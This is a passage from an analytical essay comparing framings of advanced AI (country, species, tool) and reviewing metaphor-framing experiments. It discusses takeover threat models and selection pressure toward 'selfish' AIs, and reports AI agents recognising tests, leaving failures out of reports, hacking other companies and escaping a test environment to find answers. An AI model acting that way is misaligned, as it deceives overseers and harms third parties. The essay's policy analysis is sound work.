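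The corporate adviser has the better list while the company is in control, mainly because of the audit. Investigators of a human firm have to rely on documents and on what employees choose to tell them. With AI instances, they could reload a saved session from just before a break-in and run it a thousand times with small changes to find out what prompts the instances to attack. The instances might behave better if they could tell it was a test, so investigators would have to make the reruns realistic.

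The government would be making a mistake if it only replaced the freight company's management. A new chief executive can change a human firm by giving different orders and promoting different people. At the freight company, the new executive would inherit two million instances with the same weights and the same habit of leaving things out of reports. Replacing an AI manager with another copy of the same model would achieve even less. To change the habit, the company has to retrain the model or buy a different one.

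Revoking the charter could make things worse. When a court dissolves a company, its valuable property normally goes to creditors or buyers, and the weights may be the most valuable thing this company owns. After the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, its customers' genetic data passed to a new owner this way. A court that wanted to end the break-ins would have to order the weights deleted, or at least forbid anyone to run them until they were fixed.

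The most useful step is to have the company pause all two million instances that afternoon, but neither adviser proposes it. It is easy to overlook because nobody can pause a country, and pausing a whole human firm would take weeks of argument with staff and customers. The government could then audit the model without rushing and leave the court to decide in the lawsuit who pays the rival shippers.

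The pause depends on the company's cooperation or a court's power to compel it. If the company were based in a hostile state that refused to act, the Dutch government could still disconnect its own ports and seize any property the company had in the Netherlands, but it could not inspect the weights or order anyone to stop running them. It would then need the other adviser's skills in deterrence and negotiation to deal with the government protecting the company.

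## AI as a species and AI as a tool

Some writers compare advanced AI to things that, unlike countries and corporations, don't consist of people. The best-known of these comparisons are to a new species that could displace humans and to a tool, like a drill or an aircraft. Nobody owns a wild species, so people who think of AI as one can forget that companies train it and pay for its electricity. Thinking of AI as a tool can lead people to overlook how it will behave when nobody is directing it, because a drill does nothing by itself.

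### Gorillas and the second most powerful species

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes what he calls the gorilla problem. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of gorillas also gave rise to the lineage that became human. Gorillas are much stronger than people, yet they now survive only where people let them. Russell asks whether humans could keep control of their future alongside machines much more intelligent than they are.

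People reduced the number of gorillas by clearing forests for farmland, hunting them for meat and passing on diseases. No government declared war on gorillas, and people usually didn't think of them as rivals. In the Virunga mountains of central Africa, the population fell to about 250 by 1981, then recovered to about 600 by 2016 because governments and charities decided to protect it.

The gorillas' history suggests that humans could lose control without AIs hating them or starting a war. For that to happen, AIs would need to be more capable than people, use resources that people need, and be impossible for people to stop. But the comparison can't show that this is likely, because the gorillas' ancestors did not design humans, test them or control their food supply. Russell himself proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want, which would give them a reason to accept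 correction.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo turned the worry into an explicit argument in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020). He calls it the second-species argument, because humanity would become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. It has four steps:

1. People will build AIs much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
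3. Their goals will conflict with human goals.
4. The AIs will therefore gain control of humanity's future.

The first step looked speculative in 2020 and seems much less speculative now. There is less evidence for the second, because most agents work on tasks that a customer has set. An instance that spends a day repairing payroll software is doing a long task without any plan for the wider world. On the third, the deception that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that training can produce behavior a developer doesn't want, but not that it produces large ambitions. Even if the first three steps hold, the fourth follows only if owners can't stop their AIs in time.

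Ngo's argument does not depend on the word "species", since its premises are all about AI. The history of animals is relevant mainly to the last step, from greater intelligence to control. But human control over other animals depends on more than individual intelligence. A person who grew up alone in a forest would not dominate gorillas. Humans dominate because they pass on knowledge, so each generation starts with what earlier ones learned. An AI model gets much of this knowledge at once, from training on human writing.

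The same training teaches a model human languages, concepts and moral ideas, which makes it far less alien than a species that evolved separately. This is a reason to expect that people and AIs can understand each other, but a weaker reason to expect AIs to be kind, because it is possible to understand what people value and still harm them, as a fraudster does.

### Can natural selection make AIs selfish?

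AIs might acquire harmful goals even if no developer wants them to. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that this could happen because natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development. If it does, he concludes, the most influential AIs will probably be selfish.

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Hendrycks expects AIs to meet all three. He expects customers to adapt agents to different jobs, and new models to resemble old ones because developers reuse designs and data, so AIs don't need to reproduce as animals do. He then expects companies to run more copies of whatever works best.

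Suppose some companies tell their agents never to break the law, while others only tell theirs not to get caught. The agents with the weaker rule have more options, so they will tend to earn more, and rivals will copy them. An AI built into a company's daily operations is also harder to switch off than one that is easy to replace, so it is more likely to stay in use. These traits can spread without malice, just as lions that kill other males' cubs leave more descendants without knowing anything about genetics.

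Hendrycks supports his case with the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. If z is the trait and w is how many successors an individual leaves, then:

Change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is the difference in the trait between an individual and its successors. The covariance term measures selection, and is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more successors. The other term measures changes in the trait between individuals and their successors, which for AI includes the effects of any changes developers make to a model between versions.

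Suppose two models start with equal numbers of instances. One model leaves failures out of 10% of its reports and the other out of 30%, so the average across all instances is 20%. The less honest model looks more productive, so a year later customers run twice as many instances of it and the same number of the other. The average rises to 23.3%, although neither model has changed. If both developers had also retrained their models to cut each model's rate by five percentage points, the average would have fallen to 18.3%, because retraining would have lowered it by more than selection by customers raised it.

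Meeting Lewontin's conditions therefore doesn't establish Hendrycks's second premise, which is about the relative strength of selection and developers' control. Unlike nature, developers can change every instance they run with one update. They can also pay for safety that customers didn't ask for, as Anthropic does with its classifiers. And because a handful of companies make most of the base models, there are fewer variants for selection to act on than the number of instances suggests.

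But developers compete for the same customers, so they may train their models towards whatever sells. Hendrycks points out that raters reward answers they believe are true, which can teach a model to tell people what they want to hear. Developers also can't train out behaviour they can't detect. Volkswagen's cars passed American emissions tests because their software recognised the test, and a capable model might do the same. Hendrycks adds that competition has already led researchers to give up transparency. People could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, but nobody can read a language model that way. I think he shows that selection puts pressure on developers, but not that they will be unable to resist it.

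Hendrycks's conclusion also depends on what "selfish" means. He calls an AI selfish if its behaviour helps its information spread, often at others' expense, and says this is often true of an AI that leaves a person jobless by automating a task. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies the word to AIs that help people build more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to interpret. A perfectly obedient product could do either. But Hendrycks concludes that selfish AIs "will have no motivation to cooperate with humans", which is a claim about motives and needs separate evidence.

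### Animals with owners

Domesticated animals are a better test of the species framing than gorillas, because people own them, decide which ones breed and can have them killed. Selection among AIs could make them safer if it resembles selective breeding on a farm more than natural selection in the wild.

Hendrycks expects the usual sources of cooperation in nature to fail between humans and AIs. Animals often help their relatives, but people are more closely related to cows than to AIs. Animals also return favours, but he thinks powerful AIs would need few favours from people. Selection can make one species friendly to another without close kinship, as it did with dogs, because people fed and bred the friendly ones. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began deliberately breeding only the tamest foxes on a fur farm. Within ten generations a sizeable minority wagged their tails and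 sought human company.

A species can spread without gaining power. More than 20 billion chickens are alive at any time, far more than any wild bird species, because people like to eat them. Chickens are very successful by the measure of fitness that Hendrycks uses for AI, but they control nothing. An AI population could likewise grow enormous because it is useful and remain entirely under its owners' control.

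Ownership doesn't guarantee that an animal will do what its owner wants, though. Hendrycks retells a story about a dog in Paris that pulled a drowning child from the Seine in 1908 and was rewarded with a steak. The dog kept saving children and getting steaks until people realised that it was pushing the children in. Although dogs are a friendly species, this dog's behaviour still depended on what people had rewarded.

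Surviving and multiplying after an escape is harder for an AI than for a farm animal. A pig that gets out can live on acorns and have piglets, and millions of feral pigs now live in the United States. An escaped AI needs chips and electricity, so it can multiply only if someone provides them or it steals them. People could therefore limit the spread of escaped AIs by controlling the supply of chips and electricity, which they can't do with the wild food that pigs eat.

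The comparison with domestic animals fails when an AI understands how it is being selected. Some AI models can recognise tests, and AI companies increasingly use models to develop their successors, whereas a cow can't tell an inspection from an ordinary day or help the farmer choose the next generation. Hendrycks warns that people will have less influence over how AIs behave if AIs run this development. The comparison therefore supports some confidence as long as people do the selecting and can see what they are selecting for.

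### Tools and agents

The idea that AI could stay a tool goes back to at least 2012. Holden Karnofsky, whose 2022 estimate of AI headcounts appeared earlier, was then a co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell. That year he criticised the Singularity Institute, which studied the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, he described a tool as a system that works out which action would best achieve some result and shows a person the answer. An agent also works out the best action, but takes it itself. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which suggests a route but leaves the driving to the user.

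The same model can be a tool or an agent, depending on whether it only presents its output or acts on it. An instance that suggests a change to a program is a tool in Karnofsky's sense. If it is given permission to edit files and run commands, it becomes an agent, even though its weights are the same.

Gwern Branwen replied in 2016, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that competition would push people to take that step, because agents would be faster and more intelligent than tools. Waiting for a human slows the system down. Suppose a job takes 200 decisions, and the AI makes each in three seconds. It finishes in ten minutes if it works alone, but if a person spends two minutes approving each decision, the job takes nearly seven hours. Branwen also argued that agents learn better, because they can choose which experiments to run, what data to collect and what to think about next.

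Branwen was right that AI would move from tools toward agents. By 2026, AI companies were selling agents that could work for many hours unaided, like those that searched for enzymes. However, the pressure he described can be resisted. Autopilots fly most of an airliner's cruise, but airlines still employ two pilots because regulators require them. The law can keep a person in charge of a decision where mistakes are serious enough, as long as it applies to competitors too.

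In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that very capable AI need not be a single agent. He described AI as a collection of services, each with a limited task, budget and time. One service might design a bridge while another checks the design. Developing new services would itself be a service, so AI could speed up its own development without any system that had the goal of improving itself.

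Drexler's picture partly fits the market of 2026. Customers buy bounded tasks, and most sessions end when the task does. But a few general models perform nearly all of these tasks, so the service that checks a bridge may be a copy of the one that designed it and have the same blind spots. Drexler's safeguards depend on services being more separate than these are.

### Normal technology

The best-known recent statement of the tool framing is *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They describe AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of", and contrast this with treating it as a separate species. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They argue that people can keep control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs,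 and that AI's largest economic effects will take decades.

Their forecast rests on treating the invention of AI methods, the development of products, and adoption by people and firms as separate stages, each with its own speed limit. Electricity is the standard example of slow adoption. Power stations opened in American cities in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors still drove less than a tenth of factory machinery. Owners gained most only after rebuilding their factories around the motors.

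This supports paying attention to adoption, which the country framing encourages people to skip. Fifty million geniuses would be of limited use to a hospital that couldn't act on their advice because of its rules, records and staff. But an attacker can hack a hospital without reorganising it, so slow adoption is little protection against misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this, and their argument about misuse depends instead on whether defenders can keep up.

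In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects. They want serious institutional reform and more resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand harm and recover. They also take seriously the possibility that AI could automate AI research. None of their four main theses repeats the claim that AI is a tool.

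They see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended tasks. They had frontier agents write research papers, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. This is useful evidence about how soon AI might take over research, but it doesn't show that agents are easy to control. By their distinction, agents should improve quickly at hacking, because it is easy to check whether a break-in worked. An agent can therefore be very good at hacking while still being poor at research.

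The tool framing fits the agents of 2026 least well when they do something that no user asked for. Unreleased models hacked the company Hugging Face, and Moonshot's K3 got out of its test environment to look up the answers. A faulty drill can injure someone, but it doesn't look for a way around its safety guard. To predict what an agent will do, an engineer has to ask what it is trying to achieve and what is in its way, as people normally do with animals and employees.

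Someone could reply that these are only engineering faults that better testing will deal with. Kapoor and Narayanan have helped to develop such tests. A paper they co-wrote proposes measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy (described in Berkman Klein Center, 2026). The distinction is important for long jobs, because an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. But reliability tests are designed to catch mistakes, and an agent that reliably pursues the wrong aim could do well on them.

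*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, calls their view of AI as merely a new tool "deeply wrong" but allows that their policy conclusions may be correct. It argues that they conclude too quickly that AI is continuous with past technologies because its effects arrive gradually. That criticism seems right about control. Companies might take 30 years to adopt agents fully, and the agents could still behave in ways no earlier technology did.

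The tool framing is much better than the species framing for assigning responsibility. If an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, someone trained it, someone gave it access and someone was supposed to be watching it. A court that treats the agent as a product will look for those people, but describing it as a member of a species makes the break-in sound like bad luck that nobody is responsible for.

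### Aircraft at home, a country abroad

Few writers use only one framing. In his June essay, Amodei calls AI models "tools of global and national strategic consequence". He compares them to cars, aircraft and drugs when he discusses regulation, and to a country of 100 million geniuses when he discusses rival states. He adds that the most powerful systems may soon be more like nuclear materials that could be made into weapons.

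His proposals for regulation at home follow the aircraft comparison closely. Models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power would have to pass a qualified third party's tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers arrive sooner. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks in those areas, under rules to prevent political favouritism. Abroad, he wants democracies to share chips with one another, deny them to adversaries and defend each other against hostile AI.

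Amodei does not necessarily contradict himself by using both comparisons. His aircraft comparison is about whether a model is safe to release, while his country comparison is about how much power its owner gains. A regulator deciding whether passengers may board an aircraft needs to know if it is safe. But when a defence ministry counts another country's aircraft, it needs to know what that country could do with them, and a reliable fighter is more worrying than one that crashes.

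The two halves of Amodei's policy conflict over how much time to spend on testing. If a nation three years behind in AI is like an army of medieval swordsmen, every month a government spends testing weakens its military position. Certifying a new airliner usually takes years, while AI companies release new models every few months. Amodei would keep chips from adversaries to give democracies time to test, so his domestic policy depends on how well the export controls work.

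Aircraft regulation is also harder to copy than it looks. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people after software pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor. The American regulator had left much of the approval work to Boeing employees, and Boeing understood the software far better than the regulator did. AI companies have at least as large a knowledge advantage over any government. Regulators were able to ground every 737 MAX after the second crash, but nobody can recall an AI model's weights once they are published.

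An aircraft also behaves the same whether or not an inspector is watching, but an AI model might recognise a test and behave differently. Amodei's test for loss of control would therefore need methods that no aviation authority uses, such as examining the model's internal workings. Passengers are in danger only once an aircraft carries them, whereas a very capable model could do harm inside the company before anyone decides whether to release it, so an aviation-style rule that began at release would come too late to prevent that harm.

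An adviser using the country comparison would notice this problem, because anyone who pictured 50 million geniuses would worry about them whether or not they were for sale. Amodei's division by purpose is therefore sound as long as regulators who treat AI like aircraft at home don't also assume that AI, like an aircraft, has no intentions of its own.

### Licences and the power to block a release

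American politicians and advocacy groups mix framings too. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding safety standards. They complained that technology companies could not set rules for the safety of "their products", and also described models "escaping human oversight". In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Adam Schiff (2026) warned of developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents". As a remedy, he proposed a bill in December to license AI models, as governments license aircraft and drugs.

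Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare his bill with two others in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI and give the government power to block dangerous models. None has become law, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft.

| Bill | What the government could do | Who would test the models |
|---|---|---|
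| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Refuse the approval that an advanced model would need before release | Independent organisations |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Block models that seem unacceptably dangerous, and limit how fast capabilities grow | Government evaluators inside the companies |

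These bills go further than Washington was willing to go a few months earlier. According to the Hoover Institution, an executive order in June set up voluntary sharing of models with federal evaluators and ruled out any reading of it as mandatory licensing. By December, Hashim and colleagues were describing the MONITOR Act as in effect formalising what the Trump administration was already doing. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft in September would have overridden state AI laws, but none of the three later bills overrides stronger state laws.

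The SAFE AI Act combines the framings most thoroughly. It treats a model as a product that must meet government standards, but it would also have models tested before companies use them internally, which closes the gap in the aircraft comparison. Its sponsors were thinking about how models behave. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". The draft would let the regulator require meaningful human oversight of AI development, so people would keep choosing what the next generation of models is like.

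The draft SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The closest old rule is the English common law on dog bites, which made owners pay if they knew their dog was dangerous, even if they hadn't told it to bite. The law recognised that the dog had acted by itself and still held the owner responsible. A developer that has seen its model hack in tests is in a similar position, and the Act would apparently not accept the defence that the developer never intended an attack.

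Some people who see AI as a tool oppose licensing. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) argues against giving governments continuing authority over which models companies may release. They say the burden would fall on companies that build useful tools instead of on the criminals who misuse them. Open models are at most months behind the best closed ones, so a government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities out of reach would have to restrict open models too, and then perhaps research. They recall that in the 1990s the American government tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it, and that this software later made online banking possible.

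Kapoor and Narayanan would put the effort into resilience. Governments could pay experts to find flaws in the software of hospitals and power grids, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. These measures work whether the attacker uses a licensed model, a stolen one or no AI at all, and they would still help if American licensing failed to stop a Chinese company from publishing a model's weights.

Their objection is strongest against licensing as a way to prevent misuse. It is much weaker when a model breaks into a company without a criminal telling it to, because then the developer is not an innocent toolmaker. Aircraft need licences and encryption software mostly doesn't, because an aircraft can kill people even when used properly. AI can do harm both when it is misused and when it is used properly, so whether it is a "tool" doesn't settle whether it should need a licence. A government could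 reasonably license models for how they behave on their own and rely mainly on resilience against misuse.

Some politicians think that no licence could make the most powerful systems safe. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a September bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. A ban makes sense if superintelligence would be like a more capable species that nobody could control, since a regulator can't certify something it couldn't stop. It makes much less sense if people can test such systems and switch them off. The bill's supporters and opponents therefore disagree mainly about whether owners could keep control of these systems. The SAFE AI Act's limits on capability growth would give researchers more time to find out.

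Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt dangerous models. An official using that power would have to decide quickly, with few of the act's test results, whether a model's behaviour was a fault to repair or a sign that its developer was losing control.

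## Do framings change what people decide?

An official who has a few hours to decide whether to halt an AI model may act on the first comparison that comes to mind. One who thinks of the model as a product might recall it, while one who thinks of it as a country might try to find out what it wants. A bad inference from a comparison does harm only if somebody draws it and acts on it. Psychologists have studied how people respond to comparisons mostly by asking them about crime.

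### Crime as a beast or a virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in the invented city of Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and the other half read that it was a virus infecting the city. The crime figures were the same in both versions. When the researchers asked what Addison should do, 74% of the students who read about a beast proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. The rest wanted reforms such as better schools.

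Further experiments, with people recruited online, tested how the metaphor worked. Changing only one word, from "beast" to "virus", still produced a gap of 71% to 54%. The gap disappeared when people merely thought of a synonym for one of the words before reading a report without the metaphor. It also disappeared when the metaphor came in the last sentence, which suggests that the metaphor works by changing how people interpret what they read next. Only 3% of the students identified the metaphor as the part of the report that had influenced them, and most pointed to the statistics.

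Thibodeau and Boroditsky calculated that the metaphor's effect on opinion was about twice as large as the difference between Republicans and Democrats. Most people who read the virus version still proposed enforcement, so the metaphor changed the size of the majority but didn't reverse it.

### The dispute over neighbourhood watch

*When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) reports four attempts to reproduce the result, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States, with 253, 259, 252 and 1,026 people. The researchers added a group that read that crime was a "problem", so that they could compare each metaphor with a plain description. They found no effect of the metaphor in any of the experiments. The first three were too small to detect a small effect reliably, but the fourth was designed to do so.

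Two of the experiments also asked for people's views before they read the report. Support for enforcement rose after they read it, whichever word it used. Part of the rise may have occurred because the earlier question was about the country's largest cities in general, while the later one was about a single city where crime was soaring. But it is quite possible that a vivid account of 50 million geniuses would alarm readers just as much without the word "country".

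Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015) that the problem was one of the five measures offered, neighbourhood watch programmes. Steen and colleagues had counted these as enforcement, as Thibodeau and Boroditsky had in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013). In 2011, 35 people had rated neighbourhood watch slightly closer to enforcement than to reform, but by 2014 a new group of 242 people rated it closer to reform.

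Thibodeau and Boroditsky combined part of the largest experiment by Steen and colleagues with a new one of their own. In the combined data, 32% of people who read about crime as a virus chose neighbourhood watch, compared with 20% of those who read about it as a beast, so the metaphor seems to have affected people's choices. With neighbourhood watch counted as reform, 34.0% of beast readers and 29.6% of virus readers chose enforcement. If the metaphor had no effect, a gap at least this large would still arise by chance about one time in six. The difference was statistically significant only in a model that adjusted for factors such as age and party. Under the old classification, which counted neighbourhood watch as enforcement, virus readers chose enforcement more often than beast readers.

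A cleaner test offered 521 people only two options, more street patrols or better schools. Patrols were chosen by 61.0% of those who read the beast metaphor and 53.4% of those who read the virus metaphor. The difference is probably real, but it is less than half the size of the original effect. Republicans were 22 percentage points more likely than Democrats to choose patrols, so party now mattered nearly three times as much as the metaphor.

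| Experiment | People | Chose enforcement after "beast" | Chose enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, several metaphorical phrases | 485 | 74% | 56% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, one word | 253 | 71% | 54% |
| Steen and colleagues, 2014, largest experiment | 1,026 (about a third read "problem") | 53% | 55% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015, two options | 521 | 61% | 53% |

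In *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, Christmann and Göhring (2016) repeated the original experiment and found that readers of the beast version again leaned further towards enforcement. But about a quarter of the 115 participants gave answers that combined enforcement and reform equally, and the difference was no longer significant when the researchers included those answers.

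### The average effect is small

Crime might be a poor subject for such experiments, because most people already have opinions about it. Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019), in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, pooled 91 experiments on many political topics, with 34,783 participants. Each experiment compared a metaphor with a non-metaphorical message, so they left out the 2011 crime study, which had no such comparison.

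The average effect was a Cohen's d of 0.11. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. An effect of 0.11 would raise support for a bill from 50% to about 54%.

Metaphorical words alone, such as "battle" for a political dispute, had an average effect of 0.04, enough to raise support from 50% to just under 52%. When a comparison organised the whole message, the effect was 0.22, enough to raise support from 50% to about 59%. For example, a news report can present an election as a race by concentrating on who is ahead, without using the word "race". Such a report also gives readers different facts from one about the candidates' policies, so some of the larger effect may come from the facts.

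If these averages apply to AI, the phrase "country of geniuses" probably has little effect on people's decisions by itself. Amodei's thought experiment could have a larger effect, because it puts the reader in the role of a national security adviser and lists the dangers of AI as threats from abroad.

The effects were also weaker on measures closer to action. Metaphors changed beliefs (0.29) more than attitudes (0.10), and the ten experiments that asked what people intended to do found no reliable effect. None of the 91 measured actual political behaviour. *Communicating telecom fraud risk in anti-telefraud messages* found a similar pattern when it described loan fraud as an enemy, a virus or an issue. In one of its two experiments, the enemy version made fraud seem more severe to people who had never experienced it, but the description did not change how much people supported action against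 fraud.

These averages could be too high, because experiments published in journals found larger effects than those in dissertations, conference papers and books (0.13 against 0.05), which suggests that weak results are less likely to reach journals. They could also be too low, because metaphors in real politics may be stronger than those in experiments. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a review of 109 studies, found that scholars who analyse political texts typically study more negative and extreme metaphors than experimenters do. People also hear a politician's favourite metaphor for months rather than once. Even then, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) note that the effects are "not inevitable", because people can always reframe an issue for themselves.

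### Korea, Munich and Vietnam

A comparison that barely moves the public could still strongly influence a few officials who discuss it every day. The best evidence about such officials comes from history. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong used declassified records and interviews to study how American leaders decided in 1965 to fight in Vietnam. He argued that they used precedents to judge what was at stake, what to do and whether it would work, as well as to defend their decisions in public. Munich, where Britain and France gave way to Hitler in 1938, suggested to them that retreat would lead to a bigger war.

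In Khong's account, the Korean War mattered most. American troops had saved South Korea from a northern invasion in 1950, but China entered the war as they advanced towards its border. Officials who saw Vietnam as another Korea would expect force to succeed but fear that too much of it against the north would bring China in. Khong thinks this explains why President Lyndon Johnson rejected both withdrawal and the heaviest bombing, and built up American forces gradually.

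George Ball, the under secretary of state, objected to comparing South Vietnam with South Korea. South Korea had a stable government and the backing of the United Nations, and it had faced an open invasion. Ball thought a better precedent was the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu, in Vietnam, in 1954. He lost the argument even though he asked whether the known differences invalidated the conclusion, as a careful adviser should when AI is compared to a country.

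It is hard to prove that the precedents caused the decision, because we can't see what officials who didn't remember Korea would have decided in 1965. Leaders may choose a precedent because it supports what they already want to do. Khong replies that officials used the same precedents in private, but they also need to persuade each other in private. Johnson had other reasons to fight, including a fear that losing Vietnam would wreck his domestic programme. China's border with North Vietnam could also have worried him without the Korean precedent.

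The psychologist Thomas Gilovich tested something similar in 1981 with an invented crisis in which a large country threatened a small one. Students read versions with irrelevant reminders of either the Second World War, such as refugees fleeing in boxcars, or Vietnam, such as refugees fleeing in small boats. Those who read the Second World War version recommended stronger intervention, though they did not rate the crisis as more like that war. This is better evidence of causation than Khong's, but students in an experiment have much less information than a president and nothing at stake.

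### What Americans compare AI to

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked a representative sample of Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like...". Between May 2023 and August 2024 they collected 11,790 usable answers, which they sorted into 20 main types, including a tool, a brain, a god and a thief. Over that period, the answers became 34% more human-like and 41% warmer by the researchers' measures.

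People's metaphors for AI, and the impressions those metaphors conveyed, accounted for about 21% of the variation in trust in AI and 18% in willingness to use it. Those who called AI a thief trusted it less. But people who already distrust AI are more likely to think of a thief, so this doesn't show that the metaphor caused the distrust. More human-like metaphors generally went with more trust, but women used them more than men did and trusted AI less.

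In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Pranav Khadpe and colleagues (2020) described a chatbot to users with metaphors that suggested either high or low competence. Hidden people wrote the chatbot's replies without knowing which description each user had seen. After using the chatbot, users who expected little rated it more highly than users who expected a lot. The metaphor changed how people judged similar performance, but the study didn't test whether metaphors change decisions about how a government should respond to a chatbot.

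### Comparisons that decide which rule applies

A comparison can also affect decisions without changing public opinion, because courts and governments treat things according to how they categorize them. AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas collects examples in *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*. Artists who sued the makers of image generators called the models collage tools that store compressed copies of pictures. Others compared a model to an art inspector who takes measurements, which would suggest that training either is fair use or falls outside copyright law. A judge who accepts one of these comparisons may decide the case by it, a much larger effect than a shift of a few points in a survey.

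Metaphors can matter long before a case reaches court. In the early 1950s, Soviet campaigners attacked cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, as a "bourgeois pseudoscience". Soviet philosophers rejected the comparison between people and machines, and researchers there came to treat computers as tools to think with, while Americans tried to build machines that think. Maas presents this as a case where a metaphor held back research, but hostility to American ideas may have been the main cause. His examples illustrate how metaphors can matter, but they don't show how often officials hear a metaphor and ignore it.

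Maas lists 55 analogies for AI, including an alien, a brain, a weapon and a judge, but not a country. He compiled the list in 2023, before Amodei introduced his phrase, so the country comparison has had little time to influence law. It could do so by affecting which agency oversees AI. A government that thinks of AI as a foreign power will naturally turn to its defence and intelligence agencies, while one that thinks of it as a product will turn to a regulator like the one for aircraft. The three bills before Congress in December 2026 all chose the Commerce Department. That suggests legislators were thinking of AI mainly as a product, although the department already had staff who tested AI models.

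### How to test the word "country"

None of these studies tested the country framing. An experiment could do so by giving everyone the same facts, for example that a company owns 50 million AI instances, which run in three datacenters and have started breaking into foreign computers without orders. Each group would read a different description of the instances, as a country of geniuses, a corporation, a species, a tool or an AI system. The framing should come in the first sentence, because the crime metaphor had no effect when it came in the last.

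Participants would divide a fixed budget among measures such as deterrence, audits, datacenter security and help for people who lose their jobs. They would also answer factual questions, such as whether the owner could pause every instance at once and whether bombing the datacenters would eliminate a model whose weights were also stored elsewhere. If participants who read about AI as a country got more of these questions wrong, the framing would have led them to invalid inferences.

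To find out whether it also led to worse decisions, the researchers would need a scenario where specialists had already agreed on the best response, such as making the owner pause the instances. They should also classify the measures before seeing any results, to avoid another argument like the one over neighbourhood watch.

The phrase "a country of geniuses" compares a population of AI systems to a country and also compares the systems to people. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that the words people use for AI influence how they understand it and what roles they let it have. Adding "a country of AI systems" and "a company of geniuses" to the list of framings would help separate the two comparisons.

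The experiment would need nearly 1,600 people per framing to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two framings. Few governments could supply that many security officials. With 150 officials per framing, researchers could reliably detect only gaps of about 16 points or more. That would be enough to find an effect as large as the one in the 2011 crime experiment, but not the smaller effects that most later studies suggest.

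### Why a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever?

Some people who think about AI risk would rather avoid most of these comparisons. They complain that speakers choose an image for its effect and that listeners mistake it for an argument. Ajeya Cotra, for example, has repeated a comparison between training an AI and raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which might be charming when small and tear off its keeper's face as an adult. Critics ask why the comparison shouldn't be to a golden retriever. The chimpanzee example shows that an animal can turn on the person who raised it, but not how likely an AI is to do so. The critics say that people should estimate that likelihood by discussing how developers train, test and select AI systems.

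The country comparison is open to the same complaint. Fifty million skilled workers who take instructions from customers could just as well be described as a temp agency, which would make readers think of employment law instead of war. Changing the image helps show which conclusions depend on it. Workers described as a temp agency could still speed up research, but readers would no longer expect them to sign treaties.

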